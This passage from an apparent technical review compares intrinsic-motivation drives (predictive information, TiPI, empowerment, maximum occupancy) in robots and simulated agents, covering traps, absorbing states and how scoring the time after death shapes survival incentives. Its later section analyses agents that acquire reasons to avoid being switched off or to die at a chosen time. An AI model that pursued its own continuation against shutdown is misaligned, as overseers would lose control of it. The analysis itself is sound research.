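| Backward, no bias | 0 | −0.66 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Backward, as its valley disappears | 0.056 | −0.41 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Forward, after the jump | 0.056 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

The score climbs until the wheel is about to reverse, then drops below where it started, so the rule never reaches a lasting maximum. The rule leaves the attractor because it follows the local slope of the score without accounting for the drop that the jump will cause. The wheel keeps changing direction because the window is short. Over a window long enough to include many reversals, TiPI would be highest with two equally deep valleys, and h would settle at zero.

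Unlike the 2008 robot, this wheel can change direction without noise or a collision, and the time between changes depends mainly on the update rate. At a rate of 0.01, the bias takes about 30 steps to cross from one limit to the other, plus some delay while the wheel reverses.

But a robot can leave an attractor without going anywhere new. If a robot spins because its two identical wheels turn in opposite directions, the equations allow both wheels to reverse at the same moment, and the robot then spins the other way. Noise, a collision or a small difference between the wheels would have to make them reverse at different times before the robot could drive away.

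### When the motors no longer affect the sensors

For a robot with many joints, L is a matrix:

L = V G′ C + T.

A deviation in the readings can affect the next readings by two routes. The first runs through the controller. The matrix C holds the controller's connection strengths, G′ holds the slopes of the tanh curves, and V is the forward model's estimate of how the motor commands affect the readings. The second route, T, covers every effect that bypasses the motors, such as that of a moving turntable.

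Suppose that the motors stop having any effect on the sensors, as they would for a robot in glue. Once the forward model has adapted, V is zero. The rule for the connection from sensor j to motor i, and for that motor's bias, is

change in Cᵢⱼ = rate × (δμᵢ δsⱼ − γᵢ aᵢ sⱼ)

change in hᵢ = −rate × γᵢ aᵢ

with δμ = G′ Vᵀ Σ⁻¹ δs and γᵢ = 2(C δs)ᵢ δμᵢ. Here s stands for the readings and δs for the deviations, and the δs in the first line and in γᵢ is the deviation after one step. Every term contains δμ, and δμ contains V. If V is zero, both changes are zero, and the controller stops learning at exactly the point where the robot has lost control. This is an inference from the equations of Martius and colleagues, not an experimental result.

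TiPI may be low or high at that point. If T is also zero, TiPI is zero, its lowest possible value, but no small change to the controller would raise it. On a turntable that carries deviations over at full size, TiPI stays at half a bit per sensor channel, and the controller can't change that either. The TiPI rule uses only the slope at the robot's present position, which is zero in the glue, whereas an empowerment maximizer can score the glue before entering it.

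The robot corrects V from its prediction errors, and the controller would keep changing until V had shrunk to zero. The robot would therefore try a variety of commands for a while. Afterwards, sensor noise would keep V slightly away from zero, which would make the controller drift randomly. If someone then freed the robot, the forward model could learn V again, provided the motor commands were not all zero.

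The rule can, however, compensate for a partial loss of control. Suppose a wheel's response to its motor drops to a tenth of its former strength. The wheel slows almost to a stop, and the term 1/(2c) then pushes c up until the loop is as strong as before, at c ≈ 12 instead of 1.2. This takes a long time because the learning speed γ falls with the square of L. At a rate of 0.01, a nearly stationary wheel would need over 20,000 steps to start moving properly again, and a wheel with no response at all would never do so.

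Learning can also fade in a robot whose motors work perfectly. When the commands are close to their limits, the tanh curves are flat and G′ is almost zero, which has the same effect on the rule as a small V. According to Martius and colleagues, the first term of the rule for C amplifies deviations. In a linear system nothing limits that growth, so the movements eventually diverge and PI no longer exists. In a robot with tanh neurons, the same term drives the commands towards their limits. The second term counteracts it and tends to keep the motors in the range where they respond most strongly to the sensors.

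They also found that exploration under this rule was sufficient for active movements in robots with many joints, but warn that it may be too restricted for "stabilizing behaviors" such as balancing. The rule has no random number generator to add variety, so all exploration starts from the movement the robot is already making, and a robot that holds still provides little variation.

### Simulated bodies with many joints

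Martius and colleagues report that the reversals helped a chain of coupled wheeled robots escape dead ends, but they give no figures. They studied the effect more closely in the Armband, a simulated loop of segments with 12 hinges and 6 sliding joints. Each joint had its own one-neuron controller, which sensed only that joint's position. The motors were too weak to pull the loop into a wheel shape, so it could roll only if the joints worked together.

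With fixed controllers and no bias, the Armband hardly moved from its place at any loop strength. When the rule could adjust the bias quickly enough, the joints settled into a common rhythm and the robot rolled. There is good evidence that the rolling depended on the rule. Over ten runs at each update rate, the robot began to travel only above a threshold rate. It stopped when the researchers set the rate to zero mid-run and started again when they switched the rule back on. A complete loss of control would also halt the updates, so it might stop such a robot too.

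The Armband also got away from walls. In one 40-second recording, it rolled into a wall, reversed, climbed over an obstacle, hit another wall and rolled back, and then repeated the sequence. It never got stuck at a wall, but the robot and its rule together had settled into a larger cycle.

The second simulated robot was a humanoid with no task. A single controller moved all 17 of its joints, and it sensed only their angles. The notes to Martius and colleagues' videos describe how it first lay calmly on the ground, then repeated one smooth movement several times until that movement faded and another replaced it. The researchers cut 40 minutes of recordings, made while the robot hung from an elastic cord, into pieces of equal length and counted how many independent patterns accounted for 95% of the variation in each piece. Short pieces needed few patterns and longer ones needed more, as one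 would expect if the robot kept moving from one simple behaviour to the next. Its behaviour was more complex with the rule switched on than with a fixed controller. Some movements also came back after a while.

The researchers ran the humanoid in four settings: flat ground, the elastic cord, a high bar and a narrow pit. In each, the robot ran for 40 minutes from three slightly different starting poses, always with the same initial controller. When the researchers compared the controllers second by second, the controllers grouped by setting and the pit group was the most distinct, so the rule had clearly adapted the controller to the pit.

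This comparison measured adaptation, not whether the robot escaped the pit. The humanoid in the pit could still move its joints, so V was not zero and the rule kept working. But the robot had no sensor for its height or position, and detected the pit only when the walls blocked a limb. Its TiPI would therefore be as high for varied movements at the bottom as for the same movements outside.

### Stumpy falls over

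A year later, *Self-exploration of the stumpy robot with predictive information maximization* (Martius, Jahn and colleagues, 2014) reported the first test of the algorithm on a real robot. The robot, Stumpy, moves by swinging its upper part. Its sensors were very noisy and produced sudden peaks, whereas the derivation assumes weak Gaussian noise. Stumpy still developed several ways of moving, including travelling in straight and curved lines, turning on the spot and swinging slowly from side to side.

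In the notes to their videos, Martius, Jahn and colleagues write that Stumpy also tipped over while turning on the spot, and that later in the same video it tried different movements and "falls a lot". In another video it stood in a wok, where the rule amplified a slight rocking motion until the robot fell over. After someone lifted it up, it went on revolving.

These falls are expected from a rule that amplifies deviations. A fall is an attractor if the robot can get up by itself and an absorbing state if it can't, and the notes describe people picking Stumpy up. The researchers also held the tipped robot in the air to show that it does not move without feedback from its surroundings, "at least not without adaptation to the new situation". This fits the idea that activity fades when the usual response to the motors disappears, but it doesn't test the vanishing gradient, because Stumpy's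 joints could still move and the researchers did not give it long to adapt.

### A robot on a table with an open edge

*Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Scheunemann, Salge and Dautenhahn, 2019) describes the experiment most relevant to traps, though it was designed to study how people perceive a robot that maximizes TiPI. The robot was a Sphero BB8, a ball-shaped toy, on a surface of 180 by 120 cm with a small hill and a pit. The surface had walls on three sides, and 16 participants stood at the open side with instructions to keep the robot from rolling off.

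Each participant spent about ten minutes with each of two versions of the robot. Both started with the same controller, which the researchers had obtained by running the TiPI rule on this table. The rule stayed on in one version, while the controller was frozen in the other.

During preparation, the researchers noticed that the robot could get stuck in the pit, so they chose an update rate high enough for it to change its behaviour and leave in under 20 seconds. The pit was an attractor, since the robot could get out with a different controller, and the update rule produced one. This is direct evidence from a real robot that raising TiPI can get a robot out of an attractor, although the researchers tuned the rate for this pit.

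The adaptive robot tended to drive straight until something stopped it, and it approached the open edge more often than the frozen robot, which mostly drove in circles and rarely came near it. Several participants remarked that one of the robots tried to leave the arena more than the other. The same rule that got the adaptive robot out of the pit also took it to the edge, where a person had to keep it on the table by hand. Scheunemann and colleagues didn't count the approaches, and they tested only one update rate, so the result doesn't show how the danger grows with the rate.

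The robot could not sense the edge. It measured its tilt, acceleration and turning speed, none of which the edge affects until the robot is already falling. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, which reports the follow-up study, explains why TiPI favours such sensors. A robot's position on a table changes very little in two time steps, so the rule can use speed or acceleration better than position. Sensors whose readings drop suddenly also work poorly because they violate the assumption of small Gaussian errors. A table-edge sensor would presumably have this problem. The short time window that helps a robot leave attractors therefore also makes it hard to use readings that could warn of a fall.

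According to the follow-up, participants saw the adaptive robot as "suicidal" when it headed for the edge, and judged it less competent. The fast adaptation that freed it from the pit also made it seem unpredictable, and some people preferred the steady circles of the frozen robot. With only 16 participants, none of the differences in questionnaire scores was statistically significant.

For the follow-up, the researchers put a foam wall around the table so that the robot could not fall off, even at high speed. The 24 participants now rated the adaptive robot as warmer (friendlier and more sociable) than the non-adaptive one by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, and as equally competent. But only the adaptive robot could drive backwards and wobble. *Autonomous and Intrinsically Motivated Robots for Sustained Human-Robot Interaction* (Scheunemann, 2020) therefore added a third study,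 with a non-adaptive robot that people could hardly tell from the adaptive one, and again found higher warmth ratings for the adaptive robot.

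## Balancing a pole and climbing out of a pit

The ball-shaped robot on the open table got out of its pit and then headed for the edge, but that experiment didn't include an empowerment maximizer for comparison. The closest thing to a comparison comes from a standard control problem in which a cart has to balance a pole hinged on top of it. One group maximized empowerment in this problem in 2008. Another added predictive information (PI) to the reward for a similar task in 2013, and also used PI to help a six-legged robot learn to climb out of a pit.

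### Empowerment keeps the pole upright

Klyubin and colleagues gave their agent two actions, a push of 10 newtons left or right. The agent sensed only the angle of the pole, divided into 101 equal bins. The 1,024 sequences of ten pushes could carry 10 bits, but a sensor with 101 values limits ten-step empowerment to log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits. Tiny differences at the start can change where the pole ends up, so they calculated each empowerment value from a cluster of 625 slightly different starting states.

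For a cart and pole at rest, empowerment is highest when the pole is vertical and drops abruptly to zero beyond the critical angle. In the simulation, a pole that falls onto the cart stops there. By the usual equations, a sideways push exerts no torque on a pole lying flat, so the agent can't raise it again and the pole's angle is in an absorbing state.

The value of zero depends on the choice of sensor. The cart can still roll after the pole has fallen, so an agent that also sensed the cart's position would keep some empowerment.

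The greedy rule kept the pole up, although the objective contained nothing about balancing and the agent looked only eleven steps ahead. But from some combinations of angle and speed, neither push could prevent an eventual fall.

A pole that leans to one side but is already swinging back towards the vertical scores up to 0.07 bits higher than an upright one, because ten pushes can bring it to slightly more angles. An experimenter can start the system in such a state, but the agent cannot reach one by pushing. Klyubin and colleagues compare these states to "Garden of Eden" states, which have no predecessor. The agent therefore balanced the pole partly because it could not reach the higher-scoring states. This small difference shows that the state with the most empowerment need not be the one a person would call safest.

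Jung and colleagues tested empowerment on the harder task of raising a pole that hangs down. They attached the pole to a motor instead of a cart, and the motor was too weak to lift it in one movement, so the agent had to swing it back and forth first. With a known model and a horizon of three actions, the agent swung the pole up and held it there for the rest of a 20-second run. Its behavior was nearly the same as that of a controller optimized for this task. A simulated gymnast with two segments also swung up into a handstand and stayed there, using a ready-made balancing action that the researchers had added to its options.

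These successes depend on people wanting the pole in a position that maximizes empowerment. Jung and colleagues note that an empowerment maximizer would fail if the designer wanted the pole at an oblique angle. Klyubin and colleagues argue in empowerment's favour that an agent with an upright pole can easily let it drop to the right if that later becomes the goal, while an agent with a fallen pole can't do the reverse.

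### A task that works against predictive information

Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, tested adding PI to a task reward on a cart-pole, which had to swing its pole up and balance it in the middle of the track. They chose this task partly because balancing conflicts with PI. A pole that stays within one angle bin has zero entropy and zero PI, while one that swings regularly through many angles has a high PI.

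The agent earned task reward only while the pole was within 5 degrees of upright. It could then earn up to 2 points per step, but fewer the further the cart was from the centre. Each attempt lasted 2,000 steps, or 20 seconds. At the end, the researchers calculated the one-step PI of the pole's angle and added it to the score, with a weight of up to 5% of the highest possible task reward.

That weight is small. The highest possible task reward was 4,000 points, so PI could add at most 200, the reward for one second of perfect balancing. A controller that gave up balancing to increase PI would have lost far more reward than it gained. The experiment could therefore show whether PI helps an agent learn to balance, but not what an agent driven by PI alone would do with the pole.

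The controllers were small neural networks that learned by trial and error. The training method made a random change to a network's connection strengths, made the opposite change in a second copy, and ran both. It then shifted the connections towards the copy that scored better. Each update, or batch, used two such pairs. Zahedi and colleagues allowed 10,000 batches, or 40,000 attempts, and repeated the procedure 100 times for each weight.

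They tried four network designs, and a fully connected network with four hidden neurons gave the clearest results. On average, it learned faster with PI than without over roughly the first 4,000 batches, at every weight. The runs without PI then overtook those with a 5% weight after about 4,000 batches, and were about level with those at 2.5% and 3.75% after about 5,000. Only the runs at the lowest weight, 1.25%, stayed ahead. The differences were not statistically significant, and Zahedi and colleagues conclude that PI brought no significant benefit in this task.

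Rewarding the entropy of the pole's angle worked better than rewarding its PI, improving both the speed of learning and the final performance at every weight tested. Entropy probably helped because the task reward was zero almost everywhere. A learner that moves the pole through more angles is more likely to bring it upright by accident and discover the reward.

The simulated cart-pole had no noise, so the next angle was already easy to predict, and learning could do little to reduce the unpredictability that PI subtracts from entropy. Zahedi and colleagues suspect that the subtraction only weakened the incentive to explore. The lack of noise also favoured maximizing entropy alone, because the learner couldn't raise entropy by seeking out random noise.

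### A six-legged robot in a pit

Zahedi and colleagues also tested PI on two simulated six-legged robots. The first had to travel as far as it could across flat ground. The researchers had chosen its body, controller and reward so that walking was easy to learn, and limits on its joints kept it from flipping over.

Calculating the PI of all 12 motorized joints together would have taken too long, because the work grows exponentially with the number of sensors. The researchers instead added up the PI of 20 randomly chosen pairs of joints. Neither PI nor entropy had a noticeable effect on how fast the robot learned or how far it walked.

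The second robot started every attempt in the middle of a walled pit. Its reward was zero if it was still inside after 25 seconds, and otherwise its distance from the pit at the end. This robot had no ready-made walking pattern. Each of its 12 joint sensors fed into each of its 12 motors, and it had 156 numbers to learn. The walls were at most 0.2 metres high, and the robot's lower legs were 0.45 metres long.

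The researchers ran each setting 30 times and counted the task as learned once the robot ended up 5 metres outside the pit. The table gives the approximate average number of batches this took.

| Height of the walls | With PI at 1% weight | Without PI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 250 | 500 | 2 |
| 0.1 m | 350 | 1,100 | 3 |
| 0.2 m | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 |

Each batch here was two attempts, so with the highest walls the robot needed about 14 hours of simulated practice with PI and about 69 hours without it.

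The PI bonus also halved the learning time when there was no wall, so part of the benefit came from helping the robot learn to walk at all. A robot whose joints hardly move has a low PI, so the bonus encourages movement before the robot has received any task reward. The bonus helped more when the walls were higher, probably because random changes to the controller rarely got the robot over them.

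In the long run, the robots trained with PI earned a task reward equal to or lower than that of the robots trained without it. Zahedi and colleagues had kept the weight constant because they wanted a lasting drive for open-ended learning. After these results, they suggested letting the weight shrink over time.

Robots that maximized only entropy escaped the pit about as fast as robots that maximized PI. The researchers argue that a robot maximizing PI could find useful regularities here, since its body and the walls made its sensor readings less predictable than the cart-pole's. But the results give no reason to credit the escape to PI's second term, which rewards predictability.

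As with the humanoid in its narrow pit, the drive did not favor being outside, because PI depended only on the robot's joint angles. The task reward favored getting out, and the PI drive produced movements from which the learner could find a way over the wall.

The pit was an attractor, because the robot could leave once it had learned how. A failed attempt also did no lasting harm, since the simulation put the robot back in the middle for the next one. These results are good evidence that a small PI bonus can speed up the search for an exit when the agent has thousands of tries. The experiment didn't test whether PI would have kept the robot from walking into the pit, because every attempt began inside it.

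### Predictive information as an extra reward in other tasks

Two other groups of experiments multiplied the task score by PI instead of adding PI as a bonus, and they got opposite results.

Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2016), in *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents*, trained a simulated six-legged robot called Svenja to walk forward. Svenja was harder to control than the earlier robots because it had 24 motorized degrees of freedom and the three legs on each side differed in length and weight. When the reward depended only on forward speed, more than half of the 30 runs made no significant progress. The robots reached the highest speeds and improved more steadily when PI had a quarter of the weight in the reward. With three quarters or all of the weight on PI, they did not learn to walk well.

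According to Montúfar and colleagues, PI helps because a learner that improves in small steps can get stuck with a poor controller if every small change lowers the score. Rewarding PI as well removes some of these dead ends, since many good ways of walking also have a high PI. The learner then escapes an attractor in the space of possible controllers, but the robot itself may never have been stuck. Multiplying the rewards may not have been essential, because the researchers report similar results when they added them instead.

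Svenja's reward included more than PI, even when PI had all of the weight. The reward's sign depended on whether the robot moved forward or backward. The robot also received a small penalty for touching the floor with its head or rear, which discouraged falls separately from PI.

In *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015) evolved small simulated networks for two tasks. One was to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, and the other was to produce a sequence of zeros and ones that was as hard to compress as possible. They ran evolution 128 times for each setting, with 10,000 generations per run. Rewarding predictive information by up to doubling a network's fitness produced fewer perfect performers in both tasks than selecting on the task alone.

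Schossau and colleagues attribute this to memory. One-step PI is highest when an agent reacts to its current reading, but both tasks required the agent to use what had happened earlier. The same problem could affect trap avoidance, because an agent needs memory to stay away from a hole it has passed and can no longer sense.

### How comparable the two pole experiments are

The 2008 and 2013 experiments both used a cart and a pole, but they differ in almost everything that matters for traps.

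| | Klyubin and colleagues | Zahedi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Ten-step empowerment only | Task reward plus one-step PI, weighted at up to 5% |
| Knowledge of the cart-pole | Complete model from the start | None, only scored attempts |
| A pole that has fallen | Stays down | Can swing up again |
| Result | The pole stayed up | Faster early learning, no significant benefit overall |

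The empowerment maximizer avoided an irreversible fall, but it had the advantage of a perfect model. In the swing-up task, a low pole only lost the learners time, so those with PI never had to avoid anything irreversible. Neither their faster early learning nor their weaker results therefore show whether PI helps agents avoid traps.

In the 2008 cart-pole, a perfectly still upright pole and a fallen pole both have a PI of zero, although empowerment is near its maximum for the first and zero for the second. The definitions suggest that a PI maximizer with a good model, a long horizon and a separate score for each life would probably avoid both states and keep the pole swinging through angles from which it could still recover, because a fall would permanently end the variation in the pole's movement.

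The learning rule for time-local PI (TiPI) does not look ahead in this way. Because it amplifies small deviations, it would probably weaken the corrections that keep the pole up, and the pole would fall, much as the real robot Stumpy did.

A related drive lends some support to the more optimistic prediction. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) tested an agent that maximizes the entropy of its actions and their outcomes, summed over its whole future with less weight on later steps. An absorbing state offers no further entropy, so the agent has a reason to avoid it long before reaching it. In their cart-pole, the agent could no longer act once the pole leaned over 36 degrees or the cart hit the end of the track. When the agent maximized only the entropy of its actions, it swung the pole from side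 to side, and one recorded episode lasted 200,000 steps. An empowerment maximizer with a three-step horizon kept the pole close to upright in the same environment.

That drive was less safe when the score also rewarded unpredictable outcomes. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made pushes unreliable in one half of the track, the agent spent more of its time there, which could shorten its life considerably. A PI maximizer might avoid the noisy half because PI subtracts this kind of unpredictability, but the experiments did not include one.

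### The missing head-to-head test

No published experiment appears to run an empowerment maximizer and a PI maximizer in the same world and compare how often each gets trapped. Chen and Prokopenko calculated both measures for a system of magnets, but the magnets learn nothing and face no irreversible choices. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) compares a curious agent with one whose reward is related to the information its action adds. In the ring example, that information falls by exactly as much as PI rises, so the experiment can't replace a test of PI.

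The workshop paper *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* describes comparisons between reward-free approaches as lacking. It compares the three approaches in its title but does not include PI. The free energy principle is the theory behind the dark-room problem, and maximum occupancy is the drive that made the pole dance.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (September 2026) is the most recent comparison, and the world it uses would suit the missing test. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. Every step uses one unit of energy, food appears and disappears at random, and the agent must visit a corner to find out whether it has food. An agent that runs out of energy can never move again. The occupancy maximizer travelled between the two corners when it had enough energy,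 while the empowerment maximizer mostly stayed around one of them.

In this grid, a long, regular tour gives a PI maximizer more varied and predictable readings than staying by the food, but it also brings the agent closer to starvation. Which one the agent chooses would depend on how far ahead it looks and whether the unchanging readings of a starved agent count towards its score.

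## Self-preservation and how the end of the sensor stream is counted

An agent that runs out of energy in the five-by-five grid stays in one cell forever, and its readings stop changing. Whether a maximizer of predictive information (PI) has a reason to avoid this depends on how its score counts the time after death. The definition of PI doesn't specify this, because it assumes a stream that continues with stable statistics. The designer has to choose a rule, and some plausible rules give the agent a reason to stay alive, while others give it no reason or even reward dying.

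### Three ways to score a life

The agent in the free room goes through its four readings in a fixed order, so its one-step PI is 2 bits. If the designer estimates PI at every step from a moving window that covers several rounds, the PI in the window is zero after the agent dies, because its readings are then constant.

If the designer adds up these values over the agent's life, a life of 1,000 steps scores 2,000 bits and a life of 800 steps scores 1,600. The agent therefore has a reason to stay alive, but the strength of that reason depends on how much PI it would lose by dying. The robot in the only dry cupboard of a flooded building collects zero bits per step, so it loses no PI by walking into the water. The agent would also choose a shorter life with more PI per step if the total were higher. A carousel with eight pictures that kills its rider after 700 steps scores 2,100 bits, more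 than 1,000 steps in the free room.

If the designer instead averages over the time the agent is alive, the score is 2 bits however long the agent lives. The agent then has no reason to avoid starvation, accidents or being switched off by a person. It would choose a carousel that kills it after 100 steps over a room where it could live indefinitely, because the carousel scores 3 bits and the room scores 2. A designer can adopt this rule unintentionally by stopping the recording when the robot breaks and dividing by the length of the recording.

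The designer could also average over an endless future. Any life that ends is followed by infinitely many dead steps, so it scores zero, and only an agent that never dies scores 2 bits. This gives the agent a strong reason to avoid death entirely but no reason to postpone it, since dying tomorrow and dying in a million steps both score zero. If every policy carries at least some fixed risk of death per step, they all score zero and the average can't be used to rank them.

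A common compromise is to add up the values but give each step slightly less weight than the one before, so the agent avoids imminent death but almost ignores distant death. If the weight falls by 1% per step, an endless life in the free room is worth 200 bits. Death after 100 steps reduces this by 73 bits, while death after 1,000 steps reduces it by less than 0.01 bits.

These figures leave out the short period after death when the window still contains some readings from when the agent was alive. If the window is as long as the whole record, this overlap can change the result completely.

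### Dying late in a fixed record

As a worked example, suppose the designer calculates one-step PI only once, from a fixed-length record that includes any time after death. The agent cycles through red, yellow, green and blue until it dies. Its sensor then shows a fifth reading, black, for the rest of the record.

If the agent is alive for a fraction q of the record, then

PI ≈ h(q) + 2q,

where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The term 2q is the PI of the living part, weighted by its share of the record. The term h(q) arises because each reading also shows whether the agent is alive, which predicts whether it will be alive one step later.

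| Fraction of the record alive, q | h(q) | 2q | One-step PI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 1.8 | 2.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 1.6 | 2.32 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.4 | 1.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score peaks at q = 0.8, where all five readings are equally common and PI is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. In a record of 1,000 steps, an agent that dies at step 800 therefore scores higher than one that lives to the end. Dying lowers the score if it happens in the first half of the record and generally raises it after that. An agent that maximized this score would protect its life for most of the record and then give it up. Pooling many lives produces the same bonus, but here it comes from two parts of a single life.

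The formula slightly overestimates PI because it assumes that each reading can be predicted from the one before, which is false at the moment of death. If the agent dies at step 800, its last reading before death is blue, so blue is followed by red 199 times and by black once. This lowers PI by about 0.01 bits. In a record of 100 steps, the correction is about 0.06 bits. If the agent dies at the last step, the correction cancels the bonus.

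The bonus also disappears if the sensor's reading after death is one it also gives while the agent is alive. If the sensor freezes on red instead of turning black, a red reading no longer shows whether the agent is alive, and one-step PI at q = 0.8 is only 1.52 bits. But if the designer uses two past and two future readings, the score returns to about 2.32 bits, because two reds in a row show that the agent is dead.

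For an agent with k readings in a fixed order, the best time to die is after a fraction k/(k + 1) of the record, and the gain is log₂((k + 1)/k) bits. That is 0.32 bits for four readings but only about 0.001 bits for a thousand, so the incentive to die is weak for an agent with many readings. The agent would also have to know when the record ends, or learn from many records of the same length. Training often provides such records, as with the 2,000-step attempts in the cart-pole experiment of Zahedi and colleagues. If falls in that experiment had been permanent, a late fall might have raised the PI term.

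### A drive that adds up over time

The rules disagree partly because the PI of a whole record is not the sum of the PI of its parts. The maximum occupancy principle, the drive that made the simulated pole swing from side to side, avoids this problem by using entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues define the value of a world state w as the expected sum

V(w) = E Σₜ γᵗ [α H(Aₜ | wₜ) + β H(Wₜ₊₁ | wₜ, aₜ)].

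The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the second measures how unpredictable their results are. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts, and γ, slightly below 1, makes later steps count less.

They prove that entropy is the only smooth measure that gives rarer paths more credit and also adds up, so that the value of a path is the expected sum of the values of its steps. Scoring the whole path therefore can't create a bonus that is missing from the individual steps. Mutual information between actions and states lacks this property. In their counterexample, the first action leads to one of two states at random, and the agent's second action depends on which state it reached. The second action reveals 1 bit about the result of the first. The mutual information of the whole path includes this bit, but the sum over steps leaves it out. The h(q) in the late-death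 example is a similar extra term, because it comes from comparing two parts of the record.

A dead agent has only one action, with only one result, so the entropies of its actions and their results are both zero from then on. Since entropy is never negative, no state can be worth less than death. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) add in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* that an occupancy maximizer also tends to avoid bottlenecks such as corridors, unless they lead to many more paths. On this view, food and water matter only because they let the agent keep acting.

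Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared this drive with two others in a grid of four rooms, each with a food source in a corner. The agents had up to nine actions, could store up to 100 units of energy, and starved by the same rule as in the five-by-five grid.

- The occupancy maximizer built up energy and travelled through all four rooms, unless the food provided very little. When its energy was low, it went to the food with almost no variation, giving up some entropy for a few steps to gain more later.
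- The empowerment maximizer had a five-step horizon. It moved back and forth between the middle of a room, where it could reach the most cells, and the food source, where it went when its energy was low.
- The free-energy agent looked 200 steps ahead and tried to match the states it expected to a target distribution supplied by the designer. Even a slight preference for the food location in the target was enough to keep it there.

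In the cart-pole, the free-energy agent kept the pole at small angles, as the empowerment maximizer did. The comparison shows that drives that all discourage death can still produce very different behavior.

The free-energy agent's caution comes from its target. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that if the world is deterministic and the target favours all living states equally over dead ones, an agent with an infinite discounted horizon behaves exactly like one given a reward of 1 for each step it stays alive. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, which uses the five-by-five grid, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote similarly give zero energy a low probability in the free-energy agent's target. They note that the value assigned to the end of life controls how this agent balances exploration against caution. For the occupancy maximizer, they set that value to zero.

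### Where the survival instinct comes from

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write that their framework "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct". One of their tests shows how much this instinct depends on how the designer counts actions. They subtracted the logarithm of the number of available actions from the entropy of the agent's choice. An agent that chooses at random among nine actions then scores log₂ 9 − log₂ 9 = 0 bits, and a dead agent with a single action scores log₂ 1 − log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Because a living agent can't score higher than a dead one, the agent acted at random and soon died.

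Subtracting log₂ 9 in every state, including the dead one, restores the original behaviour. A dead step then scores −3.17 bits, while a living step can score as high as zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues find this version hard to justify because it counts actions that a dead agent doesn't have. The two versions differ only in how many actions they assign to each state, but that difference determines whether the agent protects itself.

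The designer also decides what counts as death. In the cart-pole experiment, a lean of more than 36 degrees counted as death, although a physical pole can swing back from there. The same researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot with no reward, and it learned to stay upright, walk and sometimes jump. It died if its torso sank too low or rose too high. The robot therefore had as much reason to avoid a very high jump as a fall, even though only the fall resembles an injury.

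Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, argues more generally that this caution is built into the way models separate an agent's actions from the states of the world. Occupancy maximizers avoid death because their models treat it as a state with zero entropy. But when a real organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down and its matter disperses, which raises the entropy of the whole system. An agent that simply maximized entropy should therefore find death attractive. Occupancy maximizers avoid it only because their models, in separating actions from states, assume that an agent exists to take those actions.

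The argument is strongest when the score includes the entropy of the world's states. Kiefer notes that most of the experiments set β, the weight on that entropy, to zero. Only the variety of actions then counts, and a decaying body takes no actions. The apparent instinct for self-preservation makes sense in that case, but it still depends on first deciding which events are the agent's actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues would presumably accept this, since they describe the limits of the agent's body as part of their theory. Moreno-Bote and colleagues mention survival as a possible overarching objective, which would make the designer's choice explicit.

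Even with the usual treatment of death, an agent can earn a reward from the way it dies. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) adopts the rule that absorbing states have only one action, and gives an example with two actions that both lead straight to such states. One action has a fixed result that the agent doesn't know in advance, and the other leads to one of two states at random. If action entropy and state entropy have equal weight, the agent chooses the action with the random result twice as often as the other, because it earns one extra bit when entering the absorbing state.

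Disorder alone would not attract a PI maximizer, because pure noise has zero PI. PI's weakness is instead that it doesn't separate actions from states, so a robot whose motors burn out on the turntable can keep its 2 bits as long as its sensor works. Even if the designer adds up PI over the agent's lifetime, the agent mainly has a reason to protect its sensors and a varied, predictable stream of readings. It has a reason to protect its motors only if they help maintain that stream.

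### Prediction and energy

An agent that predicts well might be expected to survive longer because it wastes less energy. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *The Work Capacity of Channels with Memory*, show that this doesn't hold in general. They study a physical limit on how much energy an agent can extract from the patterns in its readings. An agent gains energy when it takes in readings that it can predict and puts out actions that are random from its own point of view. In each round the agent acts first and then receives a reading, and its energy gain is the long-run average of

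H(Aₜ | Mₜ) − H(Sₜ | Mₜ),

where Mₜ is its memory. One bit is worth kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant.

A maximally predictive agent remembers everything in its past actions and readings that helps to predict the next reading. If actions don't affect readings, the best agent is maximally predictive, chooses its actions at random and forgets them. If actions do affect readings, the agent may need to remember what it just did to predict the next reading. Its action is then no longer random from its own point of view, which reduces the energy it can gain.

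In the example, action 0 always produces reading 0, while action 1 produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best agent chooses action 0 about 71% of the time, forgets each choice and gains 0.272 bits per step. Choosing both actions equally often and forgetting them yields 0.19 bits by the same formula. An agent that remembers its actions to predict as well as possible gains at most zero bits, which it does by always choosing action 0.

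This result has limited bearing on PI maximizers. "Maximally predictive" describes what an agent remembers, given how it behaves, whereas a PI maximizer chooses its behaviour to make its readings both varied and predictable. The agent that always chooses action 0 predicts perfectly but has a PI of zero, because its readings never change. The most efficient agent in the example also has a PI of zero, because its readings are independent of each other. Maximizing PI is therefore a different aim from maximizing energy gain in this world, and a high PI doesn't guarantee efficiency.

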